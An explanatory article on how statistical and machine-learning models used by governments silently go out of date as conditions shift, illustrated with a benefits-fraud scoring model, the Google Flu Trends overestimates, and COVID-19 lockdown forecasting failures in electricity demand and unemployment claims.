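# How government AI models go out of date unnoticed as society changes

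## How a model can go out of date without appearing to fail

Government agencies use statistical models to help run public programmes, and many of these models now come from machine learning, which derives a formula from data instead of having a programmer write it. Tax authorities use them to choose returns for audit, health ministries to forecast demand for hospital beds, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will come back for trial. Developers fit each model to records of past cases, so its outputs are reliable only while new cases resemble the old ones. The problem is usually called drift, a change in the world after a model is built that alters how well its outputs fit reality. Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What is Model Drift?* gives the example of a fraud detector from before the COVID-19 pandemic, which might perform poorly afterwards because people had changed how they shop.

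Drift is hard to notice because an outdated model still returns an answer for every case, in the same format and at the same speed as when it entered service.

### What the models do and what they assume

Some administrative models score cases, such as by the probability that a benefit claim is fraudulent. Others forecast quantities, such as next month's hospital admissions, or classify incoming letters by the office that should answer them. Language models can draft decisions for officials to sign. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) classes both simple regressions and large language models as "automated decision systems", because both take patterns from historical data and inform decisions about people.

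Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a scoring model of this sort. People who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, describes a classifier that estimates the probability of fraud in each request, using characteristics of the claim and the outcomes of past requests. Requests with high scores go to a member of staff, who decides whether to pay without seeing the score or knowing that a model sent the case.

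Developers normally test a model on past cases that they held back while fitting it. A good result shows that the model works on cases from the same period and population. Using the model the next year assumes that features and outcomes will still be related in the same way. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) write in *dashi*, a paper on software for studying shifts in health data, that this assumption often fails in live settings. The assumption may be false from the first day of use. Liu and colleagues point out that many jurisdictions lack the data or staff to build a model, so they buy one that the vendor usually developed on a different population.

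An imaginary benefits agency receives 100,000 claims a year and uses a model to estimate the probability that each one is wrong. Investigators check the 1,000 claims with the highest scores and find that 300 are wrong. The agency pays the other 99,000 without checking them, and 2% of those, or 1,980, are also wrong. Then conditions change. Now 150 of the 1,000 highest-scored claims are wrong, as are 5% of the rest, or 4,950. The mix of ages, incomes and household sizes on the forms stays the same.

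### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians write X for the features of a case (here, the entries on the form) and Y for its outcome (whether the claim is wrong). P(X) is the mix of cases that reach the agency, P(Y) is the share of all cases with the outcome, and P(Y|X) is the probability of the outcome for a case with given features.

In an *input shift*, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. According to *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023), public employment services in Australia, the Netherlands and Flanders score unemployed people on their risk of long-term unemployment. Suppose a large factory closes, and the local office registers hundreds of skilled workers in their fifties where it used to register mostly school-leavers. If a skilled worker of 55 has the same chance of finding a job as before, only the mix of people has changed. The model can still do worse, because its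 developers had little data on such workers. *Shift Happens* (2021) shows formally that an input shift is certain to be harmless only if the classifier was already the best possible one.

A *prevalence shift* changes P(Y) but not P(X|Y). The outcome becomes more or less common, but cases with it look the same as before, and so do cases without it. Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud* reports that the error rate in Universal Credit fell from 12.4% in 2023–24 to 9.7% in 2024–25, so P(Y) changed. We can't tell from these two percentages whether this was a pure prevalence shift, because they don't show whether the remaining errors still occurred in the same sorts of claim.

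A *relationship shift* is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome for cases with the same features. Benefit fraud can cause one. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), notes that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so a fraudulent request may look like a legitimate one. If fraudsters learn to copy the profile of a low-risk claimant, requests with that profile become more likely to be fraudulent, even though the answers on the form look the same as before.

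The three definitions overlap more than their names suggest. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) observes that P(Y|X) need not stay the same in a prevalence shift, and by Bayes' theorem it generally does not. If fraud doubles everywhere, for example, a given form is also more likely to be fraudulent. Usage varies too. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists a change in prevalence among the causes of "concept drift", the common technical name for relationship shift. Checking what has stayed fixed helps to tell the shifts apart. The invented agency had a relationship shift, although its overall share of wrong claims rose from 2.28% to 5.10%. A pure rise in prevalence would also have raised the error rate among the highest-scored claims, but that rate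 halved. It would also have brought in more forms of the type that usually turn out wrong, but the forms did not change.

Each kind of shift can be sudden, gradual or seasonal. A new benefit rule takes effect on a single date. A fraud technique spreads over months as people pass it on. Solozobov (2026) warns in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that such gradual change can stay below an alarm's threshold for long periods, whereas abrupt change leaves a sharp signal. Seasonal change, such as winter flu, returns every year. An office may mistake it for a lasting change and retrain a model in January to correct an error that would have gone away by April, or it may dismiss a lasting fault as the usual winter dip.

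### Calibration and ranking accuracy

A model's quality has at least two parts, calibration and ranking accuracy. A model is calibrated if its predicted rates match the actual rates, so that about 30% of the claims it scores at 30% turn out to be wrong. Ranking accuracy is how well the model scores higher-risk cases above lower-risk ones. It is commonly measured by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong claim scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. An agency that investigates the 1,000 highest-scoring claims needs good ranking. An agency that investigates every claim scored above 30%, or budgets for the money it expects to recover, also needs calibration.

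Prevalence shift ruins calibration and spares ranking. Bayes' theorem shows why, if one writes probabilities as odds (a probability of 30% is odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.43):

odds that a claim is wrong, given its features = (how much more typical those features are of wrong claims than of correct ones) × (odds that any claim is wrong)

In a pure prevalence shift, the first factor does not change. If the share of wrong claims rises from 5% to 10%, the last factor goes from 1/19 to 1/9, so each claim's odds of being wrong are multiplied by 19/9, or about 2.1. A claim that the model scores at 30% now has odds of 0.90, which is a probability of about 47%. Every score is too low, but the order of the claims and the AUC are unchanged. *Shift Happens* describes the standard repair, which is to recompute the scores with the new prevalence, but the agency has to know that prevalence to do so.

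Input shift can have the opposite effect, lowering a model's AUC while its scores stay correct. If half of an office's claims have a true risk of 10% and half a risk of 50%, a model that scores them all correctly has an AUC of about 0.74. Suppose that a year later the office receives only new claims, half with a risk of 25% and half with a risk of 35%, and the model still scores them all correctly. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUC has dropped to about 0.56 because the claims are harder to tell apart.

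Relationship shift can damage both at once. *AI Gone Astray* (2022), a technical supplement to an investigation by the health news site STAT, reports on replicas of commercial models that predict sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. On a public dataset of hospital records, one replica's AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade, leaving it barely better than chance at ranking patients. The results come from replicas, not the vendors' own products, and the supplement discusses both technical and clinical changes as possible causes.

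At the benefits agency, calibration has failed in two directions. A model that was accurate at the start still predicts that 30% of claims in the top group are wrong, where the true rate is now 15%, and 2% of the rest, where it is now 5%. Ranking has also worsened, with a much smaller share of the wrong claims now in the top 1,000.

### What the agency can see

| Quantity | Before | After | Does the agency know it? |
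|---|---|---|---|
| Claims received | 100,000 | 100,000, same mix | Yes |
| Wrong claims among the 1,000 investigated | 300 | 150 | Yes, when investigations end |
| Wrong claims among the other 99,000 | 1,980 | 4,950 | No |
| All wrong claims | 2,280 | 5,100 | No |
| Share of wrong claims that investigators find | 13.2% | 2.9% | No |

The agency does get a hint, because its investigators now find half as many wrong claims. But a manager could conclude that claimants have heard about the investigations and become more careful, and nothing in the agency's files would rule this out. If the error rate among the other 99,000 claims had fallen to 1%, there would be 990 wrong claims there and 1,140 in all, exactly half the original total, and investigators would still have found 150. Finding 150 is therefore consistent with total errors having halved or more than doubled. *Hidden Tails* (2026) shows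 that, in general, outcomes observed only for selected cases are compatible with a range of risks in the full population. If the change had affected only claims outside the top 1,000, investigators would have kept finding 300, and the agency would have had no hint.

Comparing the model's picks with a random sample would help, but less than one might expect. After the change, 15% of the claims the model picks are wrong, compared with 5.1% of all claims, so the model still does about three times as well as chance. It would appear to be working unless someone remembered that the ratio used to be 13. DWP keeps a random control group for its advances model. For 2024–25 it reported that the model was around three times more effective than the random sample at identifying fraud risk, but one year's ratio cannot show whether a model is getting better or worse.

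The British figures also show that an agency knows more precisely what its model catches than what it misses. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that over three years staff rejected around 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, with direct savings of less than £5 million. DWP can count those rejections, but it can only estimate the total fraud and error in advances during 2024–25, at between £0 and £60 million.

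### Why no alarm sounds

Outcomes arrive late, and Solozobov, an independent researcher, uses the term "blind period" for the time between a decision and when its outcome becomes known. This period lasts days or weeks for card fraud, until customers report charges they did not make, and can last years for insurance claims. Public employment services have a long blind period because of how long-term unemployment is defined. German law requires more than a year without work, as *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) explains in a study of German jobseeker records, so nobody can fully check a prediction made in January until the following January. If the benefits agency's investigations take six months, it will not learn of its 150 until half a year after the change, and by then it will have scored another 50,000 claims. Statistical tests on incoming forms would not shorten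 the wait in this case. Solozobov injected artificial changes into a dataset of about 590,000 card transactions, and his monitor missed changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes when the inputs themselves stayed the same.

Outcome data are also selective. An agency learns the truth about the cases it acted on, and its past decisions can blind it "to the true outcome for certain instances" (*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, 2018). *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives two public-sector examples. Courts observe whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge released that defendant, and child-welfare offices observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the reports they chose to investigate. More data of the same kind do not solve this, because the error rate measured on such cases may differ from the true one however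 large the sample grows (*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, 2023). The benefits agency could collect records on its top 1,000 for twenty years and learn nothing certain about the other 99,000. A random audit, which fully checks cases drawn by chance regardless of their score, would include some of those other cases.

Outcome data from only the cases a model flags can still show that it flags some groups too often. DWP's fairness assessment compared how often the model referred people in different age groups with how often staff then confirmed fraud. The model referred some groups more often, but staff confirmed fraud in those groups less often. The department concluded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and said it would retrain the model. The outcome data covered only requests that the model had rated as high risk, so they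 could not show which groups it flagged too rarely. The assessment does not establish whether drift caused the disparity or whether the model had it from the start.

When people act on a prediction, they change the outcome data later used to judge it. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* describes how the Flemish employment service used its scores to have caseworkers contact higher-risk job seekers first. If an early call helps, some of those people find work quickly, and the records then show high risk scores next to good outcomes, which makes the model look wrong even though the help it prompted changed the outcome. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine and the University of Michigan simulated this effect in hospitals, and Medical Xpress' *AI predictive models shown to be unreliable over time in clinical settings* (2023) sums up their finding as models becoming victims of their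 own success. Retraining, the usual remedy for drift, can then make matters worse. *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), explains that records of patients whose care a model has already influenced no longer show the original link between symptoms and outcome. The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how often it does in real hospitals or offices.

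The benefits agency could face a cruder version of the same problem if it retrains its model on last year's files and, lacking better information, counts every claim that nobody investigated as correct. The new training data will then contain 150 wrong claims labelled as wrong, nearly all of the old type, and another 4,950 wrong claims labelled as correct. The retrained model will rate the new type of wrong claim as safe, giving investigators even less reason to check such claims.

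Finally, the software raises no error when a model goes out of date. An ordinary program stops, or at least shows a warning, when a date contains letters. A scoring model is a formula that turns any well-formed set of features into a number, even if the formula no longer fits the people being scored. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) wrote in *Failing Loudly* that machine learning systems "tend to fail silently" where one might hope for a warning. The agency's technical staff can monitor response times and the number of claims processed, but both will look normal.

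Someone therefore has to check, but this is far from routine even in medicine, where errors can kill. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. They add that average measures of performance can hide a decline in particular groups of patients. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, used three workshops and a literature survey to review how AI systems in use are monitored, and recorded repeated calls for further guidance.

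### The claim that 91% of models degrade

Discussions of drift often cite a figure of 91%. Fiddler AI, a company that sells monitoring software, puts it in the title of a post, *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time*, as though it were a general rate. The figure comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, a 2022 paper in *Scientific Reports* by Vela, Sharp and colleagues, whose tests were much narrower.

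The researchers applied four standard types of model (a penalised linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network) to each of 32 datasets, giving 128 pairs of model and dataset. The datasets covered next-day temperature and humidity in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient facilities of one hospital, departure delays at 15 American airports, and next-day closing prices of 11 shares. For each pair they ran 20,000 simulated deployments, each of which trained the model on one year of data up to a random date and tested it on data from a random number of days later. They divided the mean squared error at the later date by the error at the time of training, so a ratio of 2 meant the error had doubled. They observed degradation in 91% of the pairs.

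Vela and colleagues wanted to know whether models age when nothing visible happens, so they tested only pairs of model and dataset that predicted well at the start, and excluded any dataset with abrupt changes in the quantity to predict. Many still got worse. Some held steady for a year and then declined quickly. With others the typical error stayed low while the spread of errors widened, which would not show up in an average. The choice of model mattered too. On one dataset the neural network broke down after about a year, while the linear regression stayed accurate throughout. A few pairs hardly changed over several years.

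The 91% figure is the proportion of degraded pairs in a sample that the researchers picked by hand, with 26 of the 32 datasets drawn from airports and stocks, so it is not a rate for models in general. The paper states no numerical threshold for counting a pair as degraded, so the total may include both slight worsening and collapse. In *Tracking Adaptation Time*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle raise another problem with measures of this type. Accuracy can fall because a model is outdated or simply because a period is harder to predict. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) uses a stricter test on hospital data. It compares an old model with a new one, trained and tested on the same later year, and counts only the gap between them as ageing. *Drift Happens* (2026) tested image classifiers on school yearbook portraits from different decades and also found wide variation. One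 large model dropped from 91.0% accuracy to 70.7% on later pictures, while another, in a different training set-up, rose from 85.9% to 91.4%.

The figure has a more basic limitation for government, in that Vela and colleagues tested no system that an agency used to make decisions about people. Their simulations could compare each prediction with what happened, because a forecast does not change the weather in Basel and an airport records the delay of every flight, including those that nobody expected to be late. The benefits agency can make that comparison for only 1% of its claims.

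## Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends was a service that used Google searches to estimate what share of American doctor visits were for flu-like illness. Google developed it with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and launched it in November 2008. Its intended users included health officials, who rely on such estimates to distribute vaccine and advise the public.

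Unlike the benefits agency, Flu Trends had complete outcome data. One to two weeks after each estimate, the CDC published the figure Google had tried to match, so anyone could compare the two. Even so, the estimates ran too high for about a year and a half before the problem became widely known.

### How Google chose 45 search terms

The CDC calculates its percentage from weekly reports by a network of doctors and clinics on how many of their patients have influenza-like illness (ILI). ILI means symptoms such as fever and cough, whether or not flu causes them. Google wanted to produce the same percentage with a delay of about one day.

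Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe the method. They took the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and calculated each query's share of all searches, week by week. They then tested how well each query on its own tracked the CDC's percentage in each of nine regions, which meant fitting 450 million small models. They ranked the queries by average correlation, added up the top few, and kept adding more until the total stopped getting better at predicting weeks they had held back. The best total used 45 queries. The final formula was

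log-odds of an ILI visit = β₀ + β₁ × (log-odds that a search is one of the 45)

The Google Flu Trends model had two constants, which were fitted to 1,152 data points, 128 weeks in each of nine regions. For 42 later weeks, the model's flu estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

With so many candidates and so few data points, some queries will match by luck. If an unrelated query had one chance in 100,000 of following the flu curve closely, about 500 out of 50 million would do so. The 1,152 points also contain less information than the same number of independent points would, because neighbouring weeks are alike and all nine regions have winter at the same time. The data covered only four flu seasons. Ginsberg and colleagues had a partial safeguard, because a query scored well only if it also reproduced the differences between regions. Even so, "high school basketball"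 reached the top 100 and "oscar nominations" ranked 81st, since Americans search for both in winter.

Neither query made the final 45, all of which concerned illness. But an illness query can also score well partly because searches for it rise in winter, as flu does. Many of the 45 were about bronchitis, pneumonia, antibiotics or cold remedies, which people look up every winter for reasons other than flu. The CDC published no figures outside the flu season in those years, so the engineers fitted the model without the summer weeks. The service still produced summer estimates, although nobody had validated them.

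### The pandemic of spring 2009

A new flu virus, H1N1 or swine flu, reached the United States in April 2009, after the usual season had ended. New York City had its worst flu outbreak of the decade. At the peak, 14.3% of the city's emergency department visits were for flu-like illness, while Google's estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%. In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) found that Google's national estimates showed about 3% as much illness above the seasonal norm as the CDC's data did.

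Over the same weeks, the two national series had an R² (squared correlation) of 0.91, normally considered excellent agreement. But correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together and, like AUC, is unaffected by scale. In New York City, Google's estimate rose by about 0.05 when the actual share of visits rose by one percentage point.

*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a review by Google and CDC staff, looked for the cause. Queries about complications such as pneumonia made up 48% of the search volume in the original model, and during the pandemic people made fewer of these searches than the level of illness predicted. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still followed the CDC's figures closely. This was a relationship shift, since the same volume of searches now corresponded to more illness. The review suggests that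 people may search differently when they fall ill in summer. It also says that people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic, so the CDC's percentage may also have changed in meaning.

Google switched to a new model in September 2009, fitted partly to data from the first months of the pandemic. It used about 160 queries, only 11 of them from the old model, and relied mainly on searches about symptoms. Cook and colleagues concluded that both models had "performed well" before and during the pandemic, although by their own calculation the old model's typical error had tripled, from 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. They based this conclusion on a high correlation over the whole pandemic, but for the first wave alone, leaving out two weeks of intense news coverage, they found a correlation of just 0.29. Olson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91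 over almost the same months, so the result evidently depends a good deal on which weeks are included.

### Too high in 100 of 108 weeks

Cook and colleagues promised to update the model every year. Two years later, Copeland, Romano and colleagues wrote in *Google Disease Trends*, Google's own account of what went wrong, that the company had not done so, because the 2009 model "performed quite well on subsequent years".

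Google Flu Trends did well by the measure Google favoured, the R² between its estimates and the CDC's national figures, which was 0.95 in 2010–11 and 0.88 in 2011–12. But *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that the estimates were above the CDC's figure in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. In the first week of 2012, Google estimated 2.86% and the CDC 1.74%. Flu was mild that winter, so an estimate almost two-thirds too high was off by only 1.1 percentage points.

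The next winter was more severe. For the week beginning 13 January 2013, Google estimated that 10.56% of visits were for flu-like illness, more than double the CDC's 4.52%. Winstein (2013), in *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity*, plotted the gap from public data within days, and *Nature* reported it on 13 February. Copeland and colleagues write that the start and peak of the season generally mattered more than the size of an outbreak. By Olson and colleagues' criteria, Google's estimates also put the start of the season eight weeks too early and the peak three weeks too late.

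### Media alarm, search changes or chance matches

Google blamed heavy news coverage for the model's error in 2012–13. Copeland and colleagues argue that the coverage led worried but healthy people to search for flu, a risk that Ginsberg and colleagues had described in 2009. The engineers had a filter for sudden spikes, because searches prompted by news usually subside within three to seven days. That season the extra searching lasted throughout, and the filter did not catch it.

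Lazer and colleagues doubt that news coverage was heavier than during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 or the swine flu pandemic, neither of which produced overestimates like these. The comparison with bird flu is weaker than it looks, because Google fitted the 2009 model to data that included the scare, so any query that had surged with the news would have scored badly. Their stronger objection is that, in proportion to the level of flu, the estimates were already far too high in 2011–12, before the coverage that Google blamed. Google's chart of news volume, which supposedly starts in 2004, appears to contain no news data before 2010.

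Lazer and colleagues think that changes to Google's search service were partly responsible. Google announced in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it now listed possible diagnoses when someone typed in a symptom. A person who searched for flu might then click on a suggested search about flu treatments, so Flu Trends could count more flu-related searches even if flu had not increased. In an article in *Science*, they showed that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with Flu Trends' errors. The timing is also consistent with their explanation, since the first change came two months before the long run of overestimates. But the evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published its list of queries and the researchers had to use a public tool that returned similar ones.

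A third explanation is overfitting, which would mean that some queries had matched the flu curve by chance and never had a stable link to illness. Once the original model was in use, its R² fell from 0.91 to 0.64 nationally and from 0.89 to 0.03 for New York. But drift would produce the same pattern, and the original model had done very well on the 42 held-out weeks. Those weeks came from another ordinary winter, though, when a query that merely followed the season would also have done well. In *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, the economist Castle (2021) disputes that large datasets inevitably lead to overfitting. With 10,000 irrelevant candidates and a significance threshold of 0.0001, only one passes on average. At that threshold, 5,000 out of 50 million irrelevant candidates would pass, so Google would have needed a far stricter one.

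These explanations are compatible, and outsiders had little chance of separating their effects. Google had a reason to keep its queries secret, because traffic on one of them rose immediately when the *New York Times* printed it in 2008. But Lazer and colleagues found that a file labelled as results from the 2009 model contained those of the 2008 model, and they could not find anyone at Google to ask about it.

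Google's own tests show that annual updates would have removed about two-fifths of the error in the worst week. When its engineers refitted the same type of model to data up to 2012, the estimate for that week fell from 10.56% to 8.21%, still far above the actual figure of 4.52%. The original design added the queries together, so a surge in one popular query could raise the whole estimate. A different method called elastic net, which gives each query its own weight and keeps the weights small, brought the estimate down to 5.82%. The engineers chose elastic net after they had seen the bad season, so this result probably overstates the method's accuracy.

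### The warning in last week's error

Google could have corrected much of the error in Flu Trends without knowing the cause. Unlike random errors, Google's were autocorrelated, meaning that a week with a large overestimate usually followed another, so recent errors helped predict later ones. The CDC's reports revealed each error within about two weeks, early enough to adjust the next estimates.

Copeland and colleagues give the figures for five weeks around the peak. The last two columns below show a crude correction, made by subtracting the error of two weeks earlier from each estimate.

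| Week beginning | CDC | Google | Google's error | Corrected estimate | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | +1.83 | – | – |
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | +3.97 | – | – |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | +5.78 | 8.28% | +3.95 |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | +6.04 | 6.59% | +2.07 |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | +5.19 | 3.63% | −0.59 |

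The correction lags while the error is growing, but by the third week it removes nearly all of the error. In practice it would work a little less well, because the CDC revises its first figures as late reports arrive. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) took those revisions into account. Its correction, built from the previous three weeks of Google and CDC figures, reduced the mean squared error by 44% over five seasons and by 80% in 2012–13.

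Lazer and colleagues used a regression for the same purpose:

flu(t) = α + β₁·google(t) + β₂·flu(t−2) + β₃·[google(t−2) − flu(t−2)] + β₄·[google(t−3) − flu(t−3)] + a term for the week of the year

Here flu(t) is the CDC's percentage in week t, google(t) is Google's estimate, and the two brackets hold Google's recent errors. In the *Science* article, the group compared this kind of combined model with its parts. Flu Trends alone had a mean absolute error of 0.486 percentage points. A model using only older CDC reports and the time of year had an error of 0.311, and the combined model had an error of 0.232, less than half that of Flu Trends. The searches therefore still contained useful information in the years when the service was performing worst.

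### Models that keep learning from the CDC

In autumn 2013 Google introduced a version of Flu Trends that used elastic net regression and gave less weight to searches during heavy news coverage. Lazer and colleagues found that over the following season its estimates were too high in 23 of 31 weeks and its peak was about 30% too high. The mean absolute error fell to 0.211, but this was not significantly better than the error of a forecast based on a single two-week-old CDC report. The errors were still autocorrelated, both nationally and in nine of ten regions.

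For the 2014–15 season, Google announced a model intended to learn continuously from CDC data. Google said it had previously used those data only for the initial fitting, not during the season. It also said it had retrained the old model once a year, which contradicts Copeland and colleagues. The new model was used for only one season. In August 2015, Google announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* that it would stop maintaining its own site and give the data to research institutions. According to MobiHealthNews' *Google Flu Trends website shuts down*, Google denied that it had lost confidence in the accuracy of the data.

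Other researchers had already built models that update themselves. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* continually re-estimated the link between searches and illness. Adding Google's data to past flu levels cut the error on new weeks by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how much history the model used. Yang and Santillana (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, combined past flu levels with search data in a model that adapts as people's search habits change. They report that it outperformed every earlier model based on Google searches, including the latest Flu Trends, even though it used only the lower-quality search data that Google makes public.

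Internet data helps less when the rest of the forecast is already good. Osthus, Daughton and Priedhorsky (2019), in *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts*, added internet data to a strong flu model. This clearly improved forecasts for the next few weeks, but did very little for forecasts of the peak's timing and height. Google has since returned to the idea, and Tom's Hardware's *Much maligned Google Flu Trends service gets an AI reboot* describes a newer paper from the company that applies AI to search data for the same purpose.

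Both the discovery of the error and every correction that worked depended on the CDC's weekly count. Ginsberg and colleagues wrote in 2009 that their system was not designed to replace traditional surveillance. If health agencies had closed their reporting networks because search data were faster and cheaper, officials in January 2013 would have had only Google's estimate of 10.56%.

### A rule with one number in it

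Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Flu Trends with about the simplest forecast possible. Their "recency heuristic" predicts that this week's percentage will equal the one in the CDC's latest report. From March 2007 to August 2015, its mean absolute error was 0.20 percentage points, against 0.38 for Flu Trends. With the CDC's figures as first published, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42. The average includes many quiet summer weeks, when last week's figure is a good forecast, but the heuristic was also more accurate than Flu Trends in the spring of 2009. Google's first two models became less accurate the longer they were in use, while the heuristic's percentage error stayed fairly constant.

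Katsikopoulos and colleagues attribute the recency rule's success to its simplicity, but Castle thinks the reason is how quickly it adapts. Suppose the average level of a series jumps from μ to μ* and stays there. A model built around the old average will be wrong by about μ* − μ every week until someone refits it. The recency rule makes that error only once, because its next forecast starts from the new level. However, its forecasts are noisier, because each one includes the previous week's random fluctuation. A complex model can adapt just as fast if its designers build that in. Castle also cites evidence that search data can improve flu forecasts.

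The rule also fails when an epidemic is growing exponentially. If cases double every week, a forecast that repeats last week's number is always half the correct number. The rule's inventors proposed a second rule, the trend-recency heuristic, in *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*. By then forecasters were dealing with COVID-19, in which exponential growth was common.

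## Forecasts that broke during COVID-19

In March 2020, governments in Europe and North America closed shops, schools and offices within days. The forecasts that public bodies used to run power grids and track the economy became inaccurate almost immediately, and new forecasts of the epidemic soon had problems too. The correct figures arrived quickly for all of these forecasts and, unlike the benefits agency's figures, did not depend on which cases a model had selected. Even so, repairs took from a few weeks to more than five months, and one agency withdrew its forecasts.

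### Electricity demand in lockdown

Electricity is hard to store in bulk, so power stations have to generate about as much as customers are using at any moment, and suppliers plan their output from forecasts of demand. EDF, the largely state-owned company that is France's main supplier, uses a generalised additive model (GAM), a type of regression that adds up separate effects and lets each one follow a curve. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, describe such a model and test ways to repair it. All three worked in EDF's research division. In simplified form, the model is

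demand = weekday effect + time-of-year effect + temperature effect + long-term trend + a × (demand one day earlier) + b × (demand one week earlier)

The weight *a* differs by day of the week, and each of the day's 48 half-hours has its own version of the model. The researchers fitted these versions to data from January 2012 to August 2019. Over the next six and a half months, the forecasts missed actual demand by 1.39% on average. In the first month of lockdown, the average error was 4.83%, and the model kept predicting too much demand.

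This was a relationship shift, because the same weekday and temperature now went with lower demand. Demand on every day of the week began to look like a Saturday's. The model used the previous day's demand as an input, but this did not correct the forecast. The model had learned how demand normally changes from one day to the next, including the jump from a quiet Sunday to a busy Monday, and that jump had nearly disappeared. When the researchers refitted the model to lockdown data, the weight on the previous day's demand fell most for Mondays.

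Their most successful single repair was a Kalman filter, a method that adjusts a model's weights each time a new outcome arrives:

new weights = old weights + gain × (actual demand − forecast)

The filter uses the latest error, the same information that could have corrected Google Flu Trends. The gain determines how strongly the filter reacts to that error. With a low gain, the model takes weeks to adapt, but too high a gain makes it react to random fluctuations. The researchers therefore intervened manually once, at the start of lockdown, by setting the filter's uncertainty about its old weights very high. This raised the gain until enough new data had come in.

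The table gives average errors for several of the methods they compared.

| Method | 1 September 2019 – 15 March 2020 | 16 March – 15 April 2020 | 16 April – 7 June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, lockdown date not supplied | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter, lockdown date supplied | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Original model adjusted to Italian data | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
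| Original model, every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted combination of all methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

Almost half of the Kalman filter's improvement in the first month came from people supplying the date. The Saturday model was poor on its own, but adding it to the combination improved accuracy that month because its forecasts were too low and the others' were too high.

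Italy locked down a week before France, so Obst and colleagues used Italian data to adjust the French model before any French lockdown data existed. On the first two days, the adjusted model's typical error was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the original. But Italian electricity demand recovered sooner than French demand, and from mid-April the adjusted model did about twice as badly as the original.

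The experiment somewhat overstates how well the repairs work, because it used recorded temperatures where a real forecaster has only a weather forecast, and because the researchers already knew how the lockdown had gone when they designed their methods. During the lockdown, experts had to correct the forecasts by hand. They could see on the first day that corrections were needed, because demand readings arrive every half-hour.

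### Unemployment claims that the season did not explain

Every week the US Department of Labor publishes the number of people who have newly claimed unemployment benefit. Claims rise and fall with the calendar, so the department also publishes a seasonally adjusted figure meant to remove this pattern. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates the adjustment factors once a year from past claims, and the department applies them as new claims come in, according to the bureau's *Seasonal Adjustment for Weekly Unemployment Insurance Claims*. Each factor is in effect a forecast of how claims that week will compare with those in an average week.

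Until 2020 the factors were multiplicative, which means that the department divided by them:

adjusted claims = raw claims ÷ factor

Suppose a week in spring normally has 20% fewer claims than average, so its seasonal factor is 0.8. If 200,000 people file, the adjusted figure is 250,000, an increase of 50,000. If 1,000,000 people file, the adjusted figure is 1,250,000, an increase of 250,000. But the number of people who don't file because it is spring has not grown fivefold. An additive adjustment treats the seasonal effect as a fixed number of people, so it would add 50,000 in both weeks, giving 1,050,000 in the second.

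Multiplicative factors are usually the better choice because seasonal swings in claims tend to grow with the overall level. But the layoffs of 2020 had little to do with the season. Heidi Shierholz, a former chief economist at the department, told Marketplace (2020) that about 100,000 extra people claim each January when their holiday jobs end. Restaurant closures caused by the virus did not increase the number of temporary shop workers behind that January rise.

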